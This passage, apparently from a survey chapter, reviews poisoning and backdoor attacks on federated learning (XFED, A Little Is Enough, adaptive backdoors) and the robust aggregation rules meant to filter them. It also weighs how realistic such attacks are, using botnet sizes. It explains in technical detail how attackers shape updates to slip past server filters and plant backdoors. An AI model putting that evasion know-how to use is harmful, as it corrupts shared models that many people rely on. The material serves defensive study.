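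When 30 percent of the devices were malicious and all devices held similar data, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 71.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 55.7 to 37.3 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 10 percent of the devices malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 47.6 percent. On the easy MNIST digits, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points even with 30 percent malicious. Some of the damage probably occurred because the model had fewer genuine images to learn from.

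PCDM is also less dominant than Sun and colleagues suggest. Plain label flipping lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 72.9 percent, only 1.2 points higher than under PCDM. VagueGAN, an earlier attack that uses another kind of image generator, did more damage than PCDM in several CIFAR-100 tests. PCDM is mainly meant to be harder to detect than either of these attacks.

Many earlier model poisoning attacks require the malicious devices to exchange information in every round so that their updates match. That traffic could give the devices away, and it is hard to keep up when devices constantly join and leave. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which the captured devices all run malware with the same goal but never communicate.

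Each device knows only its own data, its training software and the sequence of shared models it has received. It first computes an honest update, $u$, and then sends

$$\tilde{u} = u + \mu \psi$$

where $\psi$ is a direction that leads the model away from its proper course and $\mu$ is the size of the push. The device estimates a suitable size from how much the shared model has changed in past rounds. The push should be strong enough to do harm but small enough to pass as normal variation. Because all the malicious devices follow the same rule, their pushes can add up without any communication.

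Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, with 20 percent of the devices malicious. The table shows their results under plain averaging and under PCDM.

| Attack | Malicious devices | Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCDM (data) | 30% | CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| PCDM (data) | 30% | CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 37.3% |
| XFED (update) | 20% | MNIST | 95.0% | 13.6% |
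| XFED (update) | 20% | CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 10.0% |

Random guessing among ten classes is right 10 percent of the time, so XFED made both models practically useless. The two papers used different networks and numbers of devices, but those differences can hardly explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 77 points in one and 5 in the other. The results fit the example with ten devices, in which choosing the update directly did far more harm than corrupting the data.

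Under plain averaging, some older attacks did as much damage as XFED or slightly more. XFED's advantage appears mainly when the server tries to filter out bad updates. Twenty percent is also a lot of devices. Mouri and colleagues point out that in a system with a million participants, an attacker would have to infect about 200,000.

An attacker with more knowledge may need far fewer devices. Fenaux and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and sees every honest update before sending its own. One to four malicious devices out of 20 were then enough to defeat each of the 13 existing backdoor defenses they attacked.

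## Can the edge server filter out poisoned updates?

An edge server can replace the plain average with robust aggregation, a rule that limits the influence of a minority of bad updates. Such rules stop crude attacks like the single −19 among ten updates, but attackers can craft updates that pass them. The rules also need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

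### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The server puts the devices' values for that parameter in order and keeps the middle one:

$$g_k = \operatorname{med}\{x_k^1, \dots, x_k^n\}$$

Here $x_k^i$ is device $i$'s value for parameter $k$, and $n$ is the number of devices. With nine updates of +1 and one of −19 from an attacker, the median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the attacker sent −19 million.

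The trimmed mean removes a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest, a set called $U_k$:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

With ten devices and $\beta = 0.1$, the server drops the −19 and one +1, and the remaining eight values average 1. The server has to trim at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. If two devices send −19 and the server still trims only one value from each end, seven +1s and one −19 remain, and their average is −1.5.

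In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues analyzed both rules for devices with similar data. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything.) They proved that, for a standard class of training problems, the trimmed mean comes about as close to the right model as any rule can. The median does so only if each device has at least roughly as many examples as there are devices. A camera in a group of ten can easily meet that condition, but a phone that shares a model with a million others would need about a million examples.

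### Norm bounding

Norm bounding keeps every update but shortens the long ones. The length, or norm, of an update $u$ is the square root of the sum of its squared values, written $\|u\|$. The server chooses a maximum length $M$, scales longer updates down to it, and averages:

$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i}{\max(1, \|u_i\|/M)}$$

With $M = 1.5$, the −19 becomes −1.5 and the average is $(9 - 1.5)/10 = 0.75$. The attacker still pulls the average down, but only a little. Four attackers could bring it to zero, and five could make it negative.

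A smaller $M$ limits the attacker more but also slows training. With $M = 0.5$, the single attacker contributes −0.5, but the server also halves every honest update, so the average is only 0.4. Honest updates usually get shorter as training progresses, so a limit that is strict at first may become very loose by the last round.

### Krum

*Krum* compares whole updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced it. The server first decides how many attackers, $f$, it wants to withstand. For each update $g_i$, it finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it, a set called $C_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

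$$s_i = \sum_{j \in C_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

The server then adopts only the update with the lowest score. With ten devices and $f = 1$, it compares each update with its seven nearest neighbors. An update of +1 has a score of 0, while the update of −19 has a score of $7 \times 20^2 = 2{,}800$, so Krum returns +1. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Krum requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, so ten devices can include at most three attackers. Its proof also requires honest updates to agree closely. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a formula for this condition. With ten devices and one attacker, a typical honest gradient must differ from the true average by less than about a fifth of that average's length. Training will often violate this condition in later rounds, because the average gradient shrinks as the model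 converges while the differences between devices remain.

### Comparison with a small trusted dataset

The rules so far compare devices only with one another. *FLTrust* (2020) gives the server a small, clean dataset of its own. In each round, the server trains on this data to get a reference update $g_0$, then gives each device a trust score based on the angle $\theta_i$ between its update and the reference:

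$$S_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i) \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i \, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|} \, g_i$$

An update that points the same way as the reference scores 1, and one that points sideways or backward scores 0. The server also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so making an update larger doesn't increase its influence. If the reference in the ten-device example is +1, the −19 update scores 0 and the result is 1. The result would be the same with nine attackers and one honest device.

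But the operator must have suitable examples. A city can label a few hundred frames from its own cameras, while the company behind a phone keyboard may not have typical private messages to train on. If the trusted data covers only some of the conditions devices encounter, updates from honest devices in other conditions will get low scores.

| Rule | Result for nine +1 and one −19 | Computing cost | Attackers |
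|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | $dn$ | None |
| Median | 1 | $dn$ | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | $dn \log n$ | No more than the server trims at each end |
| Norm bounding at 1.5 | 0.75 | $dn$ | Fewer than half, and each one still has some effect |
| Krum | 1 | $dn^2$ | At most $(n-3)/2$ |
| FLTrust | 1 | $dn$, plus training on the server's data | No fixed limit |

Filtering takes more computation as the number of parameters, $d$, and the number of devices grow. Krum compares every pair of updates, which means 45 comparisons for ten devices and 4,950 for 100. On a small digit recognizer, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that rules such as the median and Krum took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. Averaging is so quick that an edge server can usually handle the extra work. DeepSight, a defense that runs each submitted model on thousands of random inputs, took 1.7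 million times as long as averaging.

Robust aggregation rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking, because they discard honest updates. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest devices. Plain averaging reached 82.0 percent accuracy, the trimmed mean 81.2, FLTrust 80.6, Krum 73.5 and the median 62.1.

### Attacks within the normal spread

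Most of these rules rely on malicious updates being unusual. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can do harm without sending anything unusual. Honest devices never send exactly the same value for a parameter. Their values have a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely they spread. The attacker estimates both from the honest updates that its own devices would have sent, and then has all of them send

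$$x = \mu + z\sigma$$

or $\mu - z\sigma$ to push the other way. The multiplier $z$ has to be small enough that some honest devices are even further from the mean. Those devices and the attacker's then form a majority on one side, and the median falls at or near the attacker's value.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 devices are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest devices to report values beyond its own. Two is 4 percent of 50, and in a normal distribution 4 percent of values are more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which gives $z = 1.75$. This seems slightly too high, because only 26 of the devices are honest and about one of them, not two, would be that far out. Counting only honest devices gives 1.43. With ten malicious devices instead of 24, the paper's formula gives a $z$ of only 0.47.

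The damage depends on $\sigma$, and so on how different the honest devices are. In the following example, seven honest devices have a mean of 1, and three attackers each send a value one standard deviation below it:

| Honest devices | Honest values | Attackers' value | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Very different | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −0.5 |

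The model learns a little more slowly in the first case and moves in the wrong direction in the second, even though the attackers stand out no more. When honest values are this scattered, even crude attacks can work. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. If two attackers send −4 and −2, the median of all five values is −0.1.

Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. If honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance between two of them is about $2d\sigma^2$. The squared distance between an honest update and a malicious one that is $z\sigma$ from the mean in every parameter is about $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. With $z = 0.5$, this is $1.25\,d\sigma^2$, so the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and Krum may well choose it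 and discard all the honest ones.

Baruch and colleagues report that attackers controlling 20 percent of the devices could reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50 percent, or plant backdoors without reducing accuracy. Plain averaging can withstand this attack better than the robust rules. Shome and Eiers (2026) tested the attack in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, with 9 malicious devices out of 25 and $z = 1$. The CIFAR-10 model reached 52.3 percent accuracy with plain averaging, 40.5 with the trimmed mean, 34.8 with the median and 23.7 with Krum. This makes sense because the nine attackers shift a plain average by only 0.36 standard deviations, whereas Krum can adopt a malicious update in full.

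Later attacks use more precisely calculated updates. Min-Max finds the most harmful update that is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Fang attack simulates the server's rule and adjusts the update until the rule accepts it. Both need information about other devices' updates, which an attacker may not have.

An attacker can also learn from the shared model. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attacker who tests each new model for signs of its backdoor. If the backdoor is missing, the server probably filtered out the last update, so the attacker makes the next one look more normal. If the backdoor is there, the attacker makes the next update more aggressive. Against nine robust rules, this method raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 47 percent, and none of the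 rules stopped the attack.

### What no rule can achieve

A server that has only the updates cannot defend against a malicious majority of devices. Suppose six of ten devices send −1 and four send +1. The server receives the same numbers whether the six are attackers or the four are, so no calculation on those numbers can show which group is honest. The server needs outside information, such as FLTrust's clean examples or a few devices known to be honest.

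Even a minority of attackers causes some unavoidable error. Yin and colleagues proved that, when all the data comes from one distribution, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attackers' share of the devices, $m$ the number of examples on each device and $n$ the number of devices. The second term is ordinary statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as more devices join. The first is the attackers' effect, and it shrinks only if each device has more data.

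With non-IID data, more examples per device don't remove the error either. In the earlier example of ten cameras, nine reported 2 waiting cars per lane and one reported 6, and any rule had to be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of two cases. The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let a share $\alpha$ of the devices report $b$ and the rest report $a$. If everyone is honest, the correct average is $a + \alpha(b-a)$. If the minority is malicious, it is $a$. The server must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least half the difference:

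$$\text{error} \ge \frac{\alpha\,|b-a|}{2}$$

If $\zeta$ is the standard deviation of the ten reports, then $\zeta^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)(b-a)^2$, and the limit becomes

$$\text{error}^2 \ge \frac{\alpha\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\alpha)}$$

For the cameras, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\zeta$ is 1.2, which again gives an error of 0.2. The squared error grows with the share of attackers the server must tolerate and with the square of the differences among honest devices. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a limit of this form, proportional to $\alpha\zeta^2$, for training as a whole, whatever method the server uses.

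An honest majority may not be enough either. *Robust Distributed Learning*, by Allouah and colleagues, considers devices whose gradients differ more when the overall gradient is larger, where $B$ measures how strong this effect is. No method can then give a guarantee once the attackers' share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. This limit is the usual half when $B = 0$, but only a third when $B = 1$.

### The FLPoison benchmark

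Researchers usually test a new defense against a few attacks of their own choosing. In February 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues published FLPoison, a benchmark that runs 15 attacks against 17 defenses. They tested each pairing on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with data spread evenly and unevenly across clients, and under two versions of federated learning, for 2,040 combinations in all.

The table shows results for the rules above and for FLAME, which groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds a little random noise. The accuracy figures are averages over the model poisoning attacks on MNIST, with one training step per round. The last column shows the average success rate of label flipping and backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 across all settings, so lower is better.

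| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, uneven data | Success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 54.5% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 9.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 17.9% |

No rule did well in all three columns. FLTrust was the best of the seven against general damage and the only one to keep high accuracy on uneven data, but it let through nearly half of the targeted attacks. A backdoored update can point in almost the same direction as an honest one, because most of it comes from ordinary training. Krum blocked most targeted attacks but did no better than plain averaging against general damage.

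Uneven data lowered accuracy for every rule in the table. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defenses exist for non-IID data. FLTrust's good result also depended on a favorable setup in which the server's examples came from the same distribution as the devices' data.

Bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi designed for non-IID data, averages the updates within small random groups, then applies another rule, here Krum, to the averages. It had the lowest average accuracy of all against model poisoning. Averaging makes honest inputs more alike, but it also leaves Krum with fewer inputs and so able to tolerate fewer attackers, which may explain the poor result.

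Two simple attacks, sending random noise and reversing the sign of every update, did the most damage on average, together with the Fang attack. The Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training, so a small camera might not be able to run it. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* barely lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 71.2 percent to 70.1 percent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the paper's formula, which gave too small a $z$, and say an attacker would need to tune the value by hand.

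Shome and Eiers obtained a very different result with a fixed $z$ of 1. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, point out that results like these are generally hard to compare because studies use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures of success. Patterns that recur across studies, such as the harm done by uneven data, are therefore more reliable than a ranking of defenses.

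### Two defenses from 2026

EnCAgg, a defense proposed by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, relies on outside information that at least two devices are honest. The number of malicious devices is unknown. In each round, the server reduces all updates to points in the two dimensions in which they differ most, then groups nearby points into clusters. It uses the distance between two known honest points to set how close points in a cluster must be. It keeps the cluster that contains the known honest devices or is nearest to them.

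Honest devices with unusual data may be outside that cluster. The server therefore trains a small generator to place artificial points around the cluster's edge. If these points connect an isolated device to the cluster, the server includes that device's update in the average. The artificial points never enter the model.

In a test on CIFAR-10, up to 60 percent of the devices were malicious and used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. EnCAgg reached 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 20.2 percent for FLTrust and 17.2 percent for Krum. Even with only 10 percent of the devices malicious, FLTrust reached just 56.5 percent, which contradicts its paper's conclusion that it withstands a large share of attackers who adapt to it. The malicious devices in this test sometimes behaved honestly, so the true share of bad updates was often below 60 percent.

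Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested EnCAgg against an attacker who knows the rule and hides the harmful part of the update in the dimensions that the map leaves out. EnCAgg still reached 94.7 percent accuracy with 60 percent of devices malicious. The attack may have been fairly weak, since plain averaging still reached 73.1 percent. A more practical concern is how an operator can be sure that a device is honest. A city might guard two of its cameras closely, but an attacker who captured one of them could mislead the filter.

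CRAFT, a defense that Shome and Eiers propose, needs no trusted devices but requires most devices to be honest. Devices often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which loses some detail. The server compresses every update again in the same way and measures what changes, including the size of the error, the change in direction and the compressed file size. Updates produced by an attack formula tend to compress differently from those produced by training. The server finds the tightest group containing more than half of the devices, gives less weight to devices further from it, and takes a weighted median of the updates.

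Shome and Eiers tested six attacks on three datasets, with 9 malicious devices out of 25. CRAFT was the most accurate of seven methods in 7 of the 18 cases and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. Older rules were much less consistent. Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.4 percent under one attack and 10 percent, no better than guessing, under another. But the main tests used similar data on every device, and Shome and Eiers say strongly non-IID data is outside CRAFT's intended scope.

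### Filtering at the edge and in the cloud

Edge servers between the devices and the cloud let the system filter updates twice. In *SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024), each edge server measures how far its devices' models are from the latest shared model and excludes the most distant ones, up to the number of attackers it expects. It then picks participants at random from the rest. With ten devices and three expected attackers, for example, it excludes three and might choose three of the remaining seven. The random choice prevents devices with typical data from taking part every time.

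The cloud then gives each edge server's model a weight, which is higher if the model is close to the shared one and if the server's devices had more data. No weight can fall below a set minimum. The main tests used ten edge servers and a minimum of a tenth of the normal weight, so a suspicious edge server could supply as little as 1 percent of the shared model instead of 10 percent.

Tavallaie and colleagues simulated 100 devices, ten of them malicious. The attackers trained their models to make the loss larger and then adjusted the length of the update to look normal. The table shows the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 100 rounds:

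| Rule | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 52% | 50% |
| Plain averaging | 25% | 11% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 29% | 31% |
| SHFL | 56% | 49% |

SHFL did far better than the other rules, but those rules ran on a single server with no edge level, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second level of filtering contributed. Reporting the highest accuracy in any round also hides later collapses, although SHFL was more stable than the other rules in the digit tests.

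A model's distance from the previous shared model is an imperfect sign of poisoning. A device that sends the shared model back unchanged would look perfectly trustworthy, while one that learns something new from its first snowfall would look less so. An attacker who makes many small changes would also look trustworthy.

### What an edge server loses by seeing few updates

Krum tolerates fewer attackers when fewer devices take part. It can withstand 48 attackers among 100 devices, three among ten and one among five. If only three devices take part in a round, as in the SHFL example, Krum cannot guarantee protection against even one attacker.

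Dividing devices among edge servers also makes filtering depend more on chance. Suppose 20 of 100 devices are malicious. A single server that receives all the updates is well within Krum's limit. If the operator instead divides the devices at random into ten groups of ten, one for each edge server, each group has an 11 percent chance of containing at least four attackers, which is over the limit for a group that size. On average, about one of the ten groups will exceed its limit.

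The server also has a harder time judging what is normal from only ten updates. An estimate of the standard deviation from ten values is typically off by about 24 percent, compared with 7 percent for 100 values. Among 100 cameras, ten might watch wide roads and send similar updates, but in a group of ten, the only camera on a wide road looks like an attacker. But cameras under one edge server share the same weather and perhaps the same kind of street, so their honest updates may be more alike and easier to filter. Which effect is stronger depends on the place.

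The cloud can correct only part of this. It receives one model from each edge server, and if that model is bad, the cloud can reduce the weight of the whole group, including the nine honest cameras, but cannot remove the one device responsible. Each edge server could forward its ten updates so that the cloud could compare all 100, but it would then send ten models over the slow connection instead of one, losing much of the reduction in traffic that justified aggregating at the edge.

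## How serious is poisoning in real deployments?

In many poisoning experiments, the attacker controlled 10 to 40 percent of the devices. A real attacker would have to capture those devices, keep control of them and wait for the server to select them. How hard that is depends mostly on how many devices share the model, so a keyboard app and an edge server face quite different risks.

### The case that researchers exaggerate the risk

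Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that poisoning is a small risk for federated systems already in use. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard uses federated learning. Some well-known attacks assumed that up to 25 percent of participants were malicious. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control as many as 250 million phones to reach that share.

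Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much smaller shares realistic. They assume attackers compromise at most 0.1 percent of devices for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software. For Gboard, these limits equal 1 million and 100,000 phones. The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of infected devices.

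The main argument for such low limits is the cost of an attack. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or exploit a popular app. Buying 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, and 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app's training code. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords or faking ad clicks.

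Mouri and colleagues answer part of this argument, because the devices in their attack never communicate and nobody has to direct them once the malware is installed. But the attacker still has to infect the devices, and the researchers' attack on Gboard is hypothetical.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at their proposed limits, with a server that used plain averaging. Their datasets included FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, and Purchase, which contains shopping records.

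| Task | Devices | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Norm bounding, which scales down overly large updates, removed most of the harm. Even with 1 percent of the devices malicious, attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in most tests. In a much longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding and did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question whether operators need anything more elaborate.

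### Problems with the accuracy figures

The results for norm bounding are fairly convincing, but those for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look. Under plain averaging, the model poisoning attack used by Shejwalkar and colleagues multiplies the malicious update by an enormous number, which ruins the model as soon as the server selects one malicious device. But they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so the reported accuracy may come from a round before the model was ruined.

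In the FEMNIST test, 0.01 percent of the 34,000 devices is about three, and the server selected 50 devices in each round. It would select at least one of the three about once every 227 rounds, and 89 percent of 500-round training runs would include such a round. The 73.4 percent is therefore probably the accuracy the model had reached before the attack. An operator who tests every version could restore that version, but the same devices could ruin the model again once training resumed.

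Selecting more devices per round raises the chance of including a malicious one. The paper mentions real systems that use up to 5,000 devices per round. If 0.01 percent of the population is malicious, 39 percent of rounds that size would include at least one malicious device. Plain averaging did as well as it did partly because the simulated server selected so few devices.

The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's introduction gives a loss of 10 points on FEMNIST from model poisoning and 2 from data poisoning, but its results section gives about 2 and 5. The CIFAR-10 test had 1,000 devices, and 0.01 percent of that is a tenth of a device, so the figure for model poisoning cannot describe a fixed set of captured devices.

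Shejwalkar and colleagues call a drop in accuracy from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent significant for a real service. They add that operators might never notice the drop, because they can't know how accurate the model would have been without the attack. By the paper's standard for significance, a loss of 10 points is serious.

The simulations cover only attacks that degrade the model overall. According to the paper's appendix, however, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a system with advanced defenses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a word-prediction model by controlling just under 0.01 percent of users, but their server used plain averaging, and norm bounding would have weakened the attack.

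### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested six backdoor attacks under conditions closer to real use. They simulated 100 devices, of which one to ten were malicious, and the server selected ten devices at random in each round. The devices differed in their data and computing power, and some disconnected before sending an update.

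Earlier studies often reported a backdoor's success rate only for the final round. Chen and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of training and measured how much it varied, because a backdoor that works in one round and fails in the next is of limited use to an attacker. They also checked whether the model still performed its normal task.

Under ideal conditions, several of the attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. Under the more realistic ones, the results depended heavily on the data:

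| Data | Result under realistic conditions |
|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Several attacks still succeeded often, but success varied from round to round |
| Film reviews and news articles | Several attacks still succeeded often, and the stronger ones did little harm to normal accuracy |
| Hospital records (Texas100) | One attack worked consistently, while three others did poorly |
| Shopping records (Purchase100) | Splitting the trigger worked at one share of malicious devices, but normal accuracy collapsed |

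EdgeCase was the attack that worked on hospital records. It plants its backdoor in unusual inputs that honest devices rarely have, so their training does little to overwrite it. Adding malicious devices did not always make a backdoor stronger, and an attacker could not easily predict what share of malicious devices would work best.

Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research substantially overestimates the risk of poisoning. Their evidence supports this for backdoors on some kinds of data. The March 2026 version of the paper omits the results on attacks that cause general damage because those results were incomplete, so it cannot show whether earlier research overestimates their risk too.

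The server in the test used plain averaging without any defense, which helped the attacker. But Chen and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would not enlarge its updates, because doing so harms normal accuracy and is easy to notice. Model replacement depends on enlarged updates, so its poor results without them on hospital and shopping records may be weak evidence about the full attack.

### How often the server selects a malicious device

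Selecting devices at random limits an attacker, but less than Chen and colleagues claim. They consider an attack that lasts five rounds, with the server selecting 10 percent of the devices in each round. They put the chance of the attacker being selected all five times at $0.1^5$, or 0.001 percent, and call this almost impossible.

That is the chance that the server selects one particular device in five particular rounds. An attacker with several devices needs only one of them to be in each round. If the server selects $n$ of $N$ devices and $m$ are malicious, the chance of selecting at least one malicious device is

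$$p = 1 - \binom{N-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

With 100 devices, ten malicious and ten selected, $p$ is 67 percent. The chance for five rounds is $p^5$, or about 13 percent, which is more than 13,000 times the published figure. The attacker can also wait for a suitable run of rounds:

| Malicious devices among 100 | Chance that a round includes at least one | Chance that five given rounds all do | Average wait for five such rounds in a row |
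|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 111,000 rounds |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | 900 rounds |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | 135 rounds |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | 19 rounds |

Chen and colleagues trained their text models for 500 rounds and their image models for up to 2,000. An attacker with ten devices would therefore take part in five consecutive rounds many times. Even a single malicious device would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds, and few attacks require consecutive rounds.

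The paper also calculates that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 devices to have at least four taking part in nearly every round. This is about right, but many attacks need far less. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their image backdoor using one device in one round.

### Defenses in federated learning software

An attack that simple defenses would stop can still succeed if operators don't use them. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use. Chen and colleagues list the features of 14 federated learning platforms, eight of which are suitable for real deployments:

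| Platform | Developer | Poisoning defenses | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE | WeBank | None | No | Yes |
| IBM FL | IBM | Krum | Yes | Yes |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | None | Yes | Yes |
| PySyft | OpenMined | None | Yes | No |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | None | No | No |
| FederatedScope | Alibaba | Krum, Bulyan and others | Yes | No |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | None | Yes | Yes |
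| FedML | University of Southern California | None | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the eight platforms include a poisoning defense. The list also includes six research simulators, such as Google's TensorFlow Federated, and only one of these, Flower, has such defenses.

The gap may be smaller than the table suggests. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise, and federated systems usually shorten long updates before adding it, which is much the same as norm bounding. Four of the platforms without a listed defense support differential privacy, so their operators may get some protection against poisoning by switching it on. Operators can also write their own filters, and a platform's feature list doesn't show which features its users have turned on.

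### Botnets and the assumed limits

Botnets discovered since 2021 are a rough check on how many devices an attacker can control. By July 2025, BADBOX 2.0 had compromised more than 10 million internet-connected TVs and other devices, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Criminals had installed the malware before customers received the devices. Krebs on Security reported that another botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than 2 million devices by January 2026.

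In the fall of 2026, Google and its partners shut down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes the botnet to Videostrong, which manufactured the boxes. The founder of Synthient, a security company that helped with the shutdown, called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative" in Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

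| | Devices | Share of a billion devices |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit for model poisoning | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Proposed limit for data poisoning | 1 million | 0.1% |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million | 0.13% |
| Kimwolf | More than 2 million | 0.2% |
| BADBOX 2.0 | More than 10 million | 1% |
| Share assumed by some attack papers | 250 million | 25% |

The comparison supports Shejwalkar and colleagues on the largest numbers. An attacker would need 25 botnets the size of BADBOX 2.0 to control a quarter of Gboard's installations. BADBOX 2.0 also consists mainly of TV boxes, few of which would help train a phone keyboard. It infected only uncertified devices, which lack Google's security protections.

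The limit of 0.01 percent looks too low, though, for a system that trains on cheap Android devices, because it assumes that deep control over many devices is extremely expensive. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the malware ran with system privileges, switched off Android's malware scanner and let its operators run commands on the infected device. That is probably enough control to replace a model update. Videostrong also sold access to other criminals, so an attacker could have paid for the devices instead of building a botnet.

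Certification did not prevent the infections either. Google requires manufacturers of certified Android devices to pass security tests, but according to Krebs on Security, Videostrong's boxes loaded the malware only after the customer first switched them on. Google has since closed that gap.

The buyers used the boxes for advertising fraud and to route other people's internet traffic through the owners' home connections, which fits the skeptical argument about money. Neither Google nor the news reports mention anyone using the botnet to poison a model.

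### Known incidents

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of poisoning in a deployed federated learning system. The best-known real poisonings, such as that of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, affected models that a company trained centrally on data that users sent.

This is some evidence that the risk has been low so far, since Google and others have used federated learning for years. But a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Investigators usually discover botnets because they produce suspicious traffic, whereas a malicious update arrives through the same channel as an honest one. The operator also cannot inspect the devices' data, and a backdoor may cause no visible loss of accuracy.

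### Edge servers with a few dozen devices

Doubts that poisoning is a serious threat depend on very large populations of devices or on institutions bound by contract. Many edge servers have neither, so much of the case for those doubts probably does not apply to them. This is an inference from the size of the groups, because Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test edge servers.

If 50 cameras train a model together, one malicious camera is 2 percent of the group. That is 20 times the proposed limit for data poisoning and 200 times the limit for model poisoning. The group would need at least 1,000 devices for one malicious device to stay within the data poisoning limit, and at least 10,000 for the model poisoning limit. Random selection also gives less protection, because a server with 50 reliable cameras may use all of them in every round.

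The danger depends on what the attacker can do with the camera. The label-flipping test by Tolpegin and colleagues used a group of exactly this size:

| Malicious devices among 50 | Fall in the share of dogs the model recognized |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 7.9 points |

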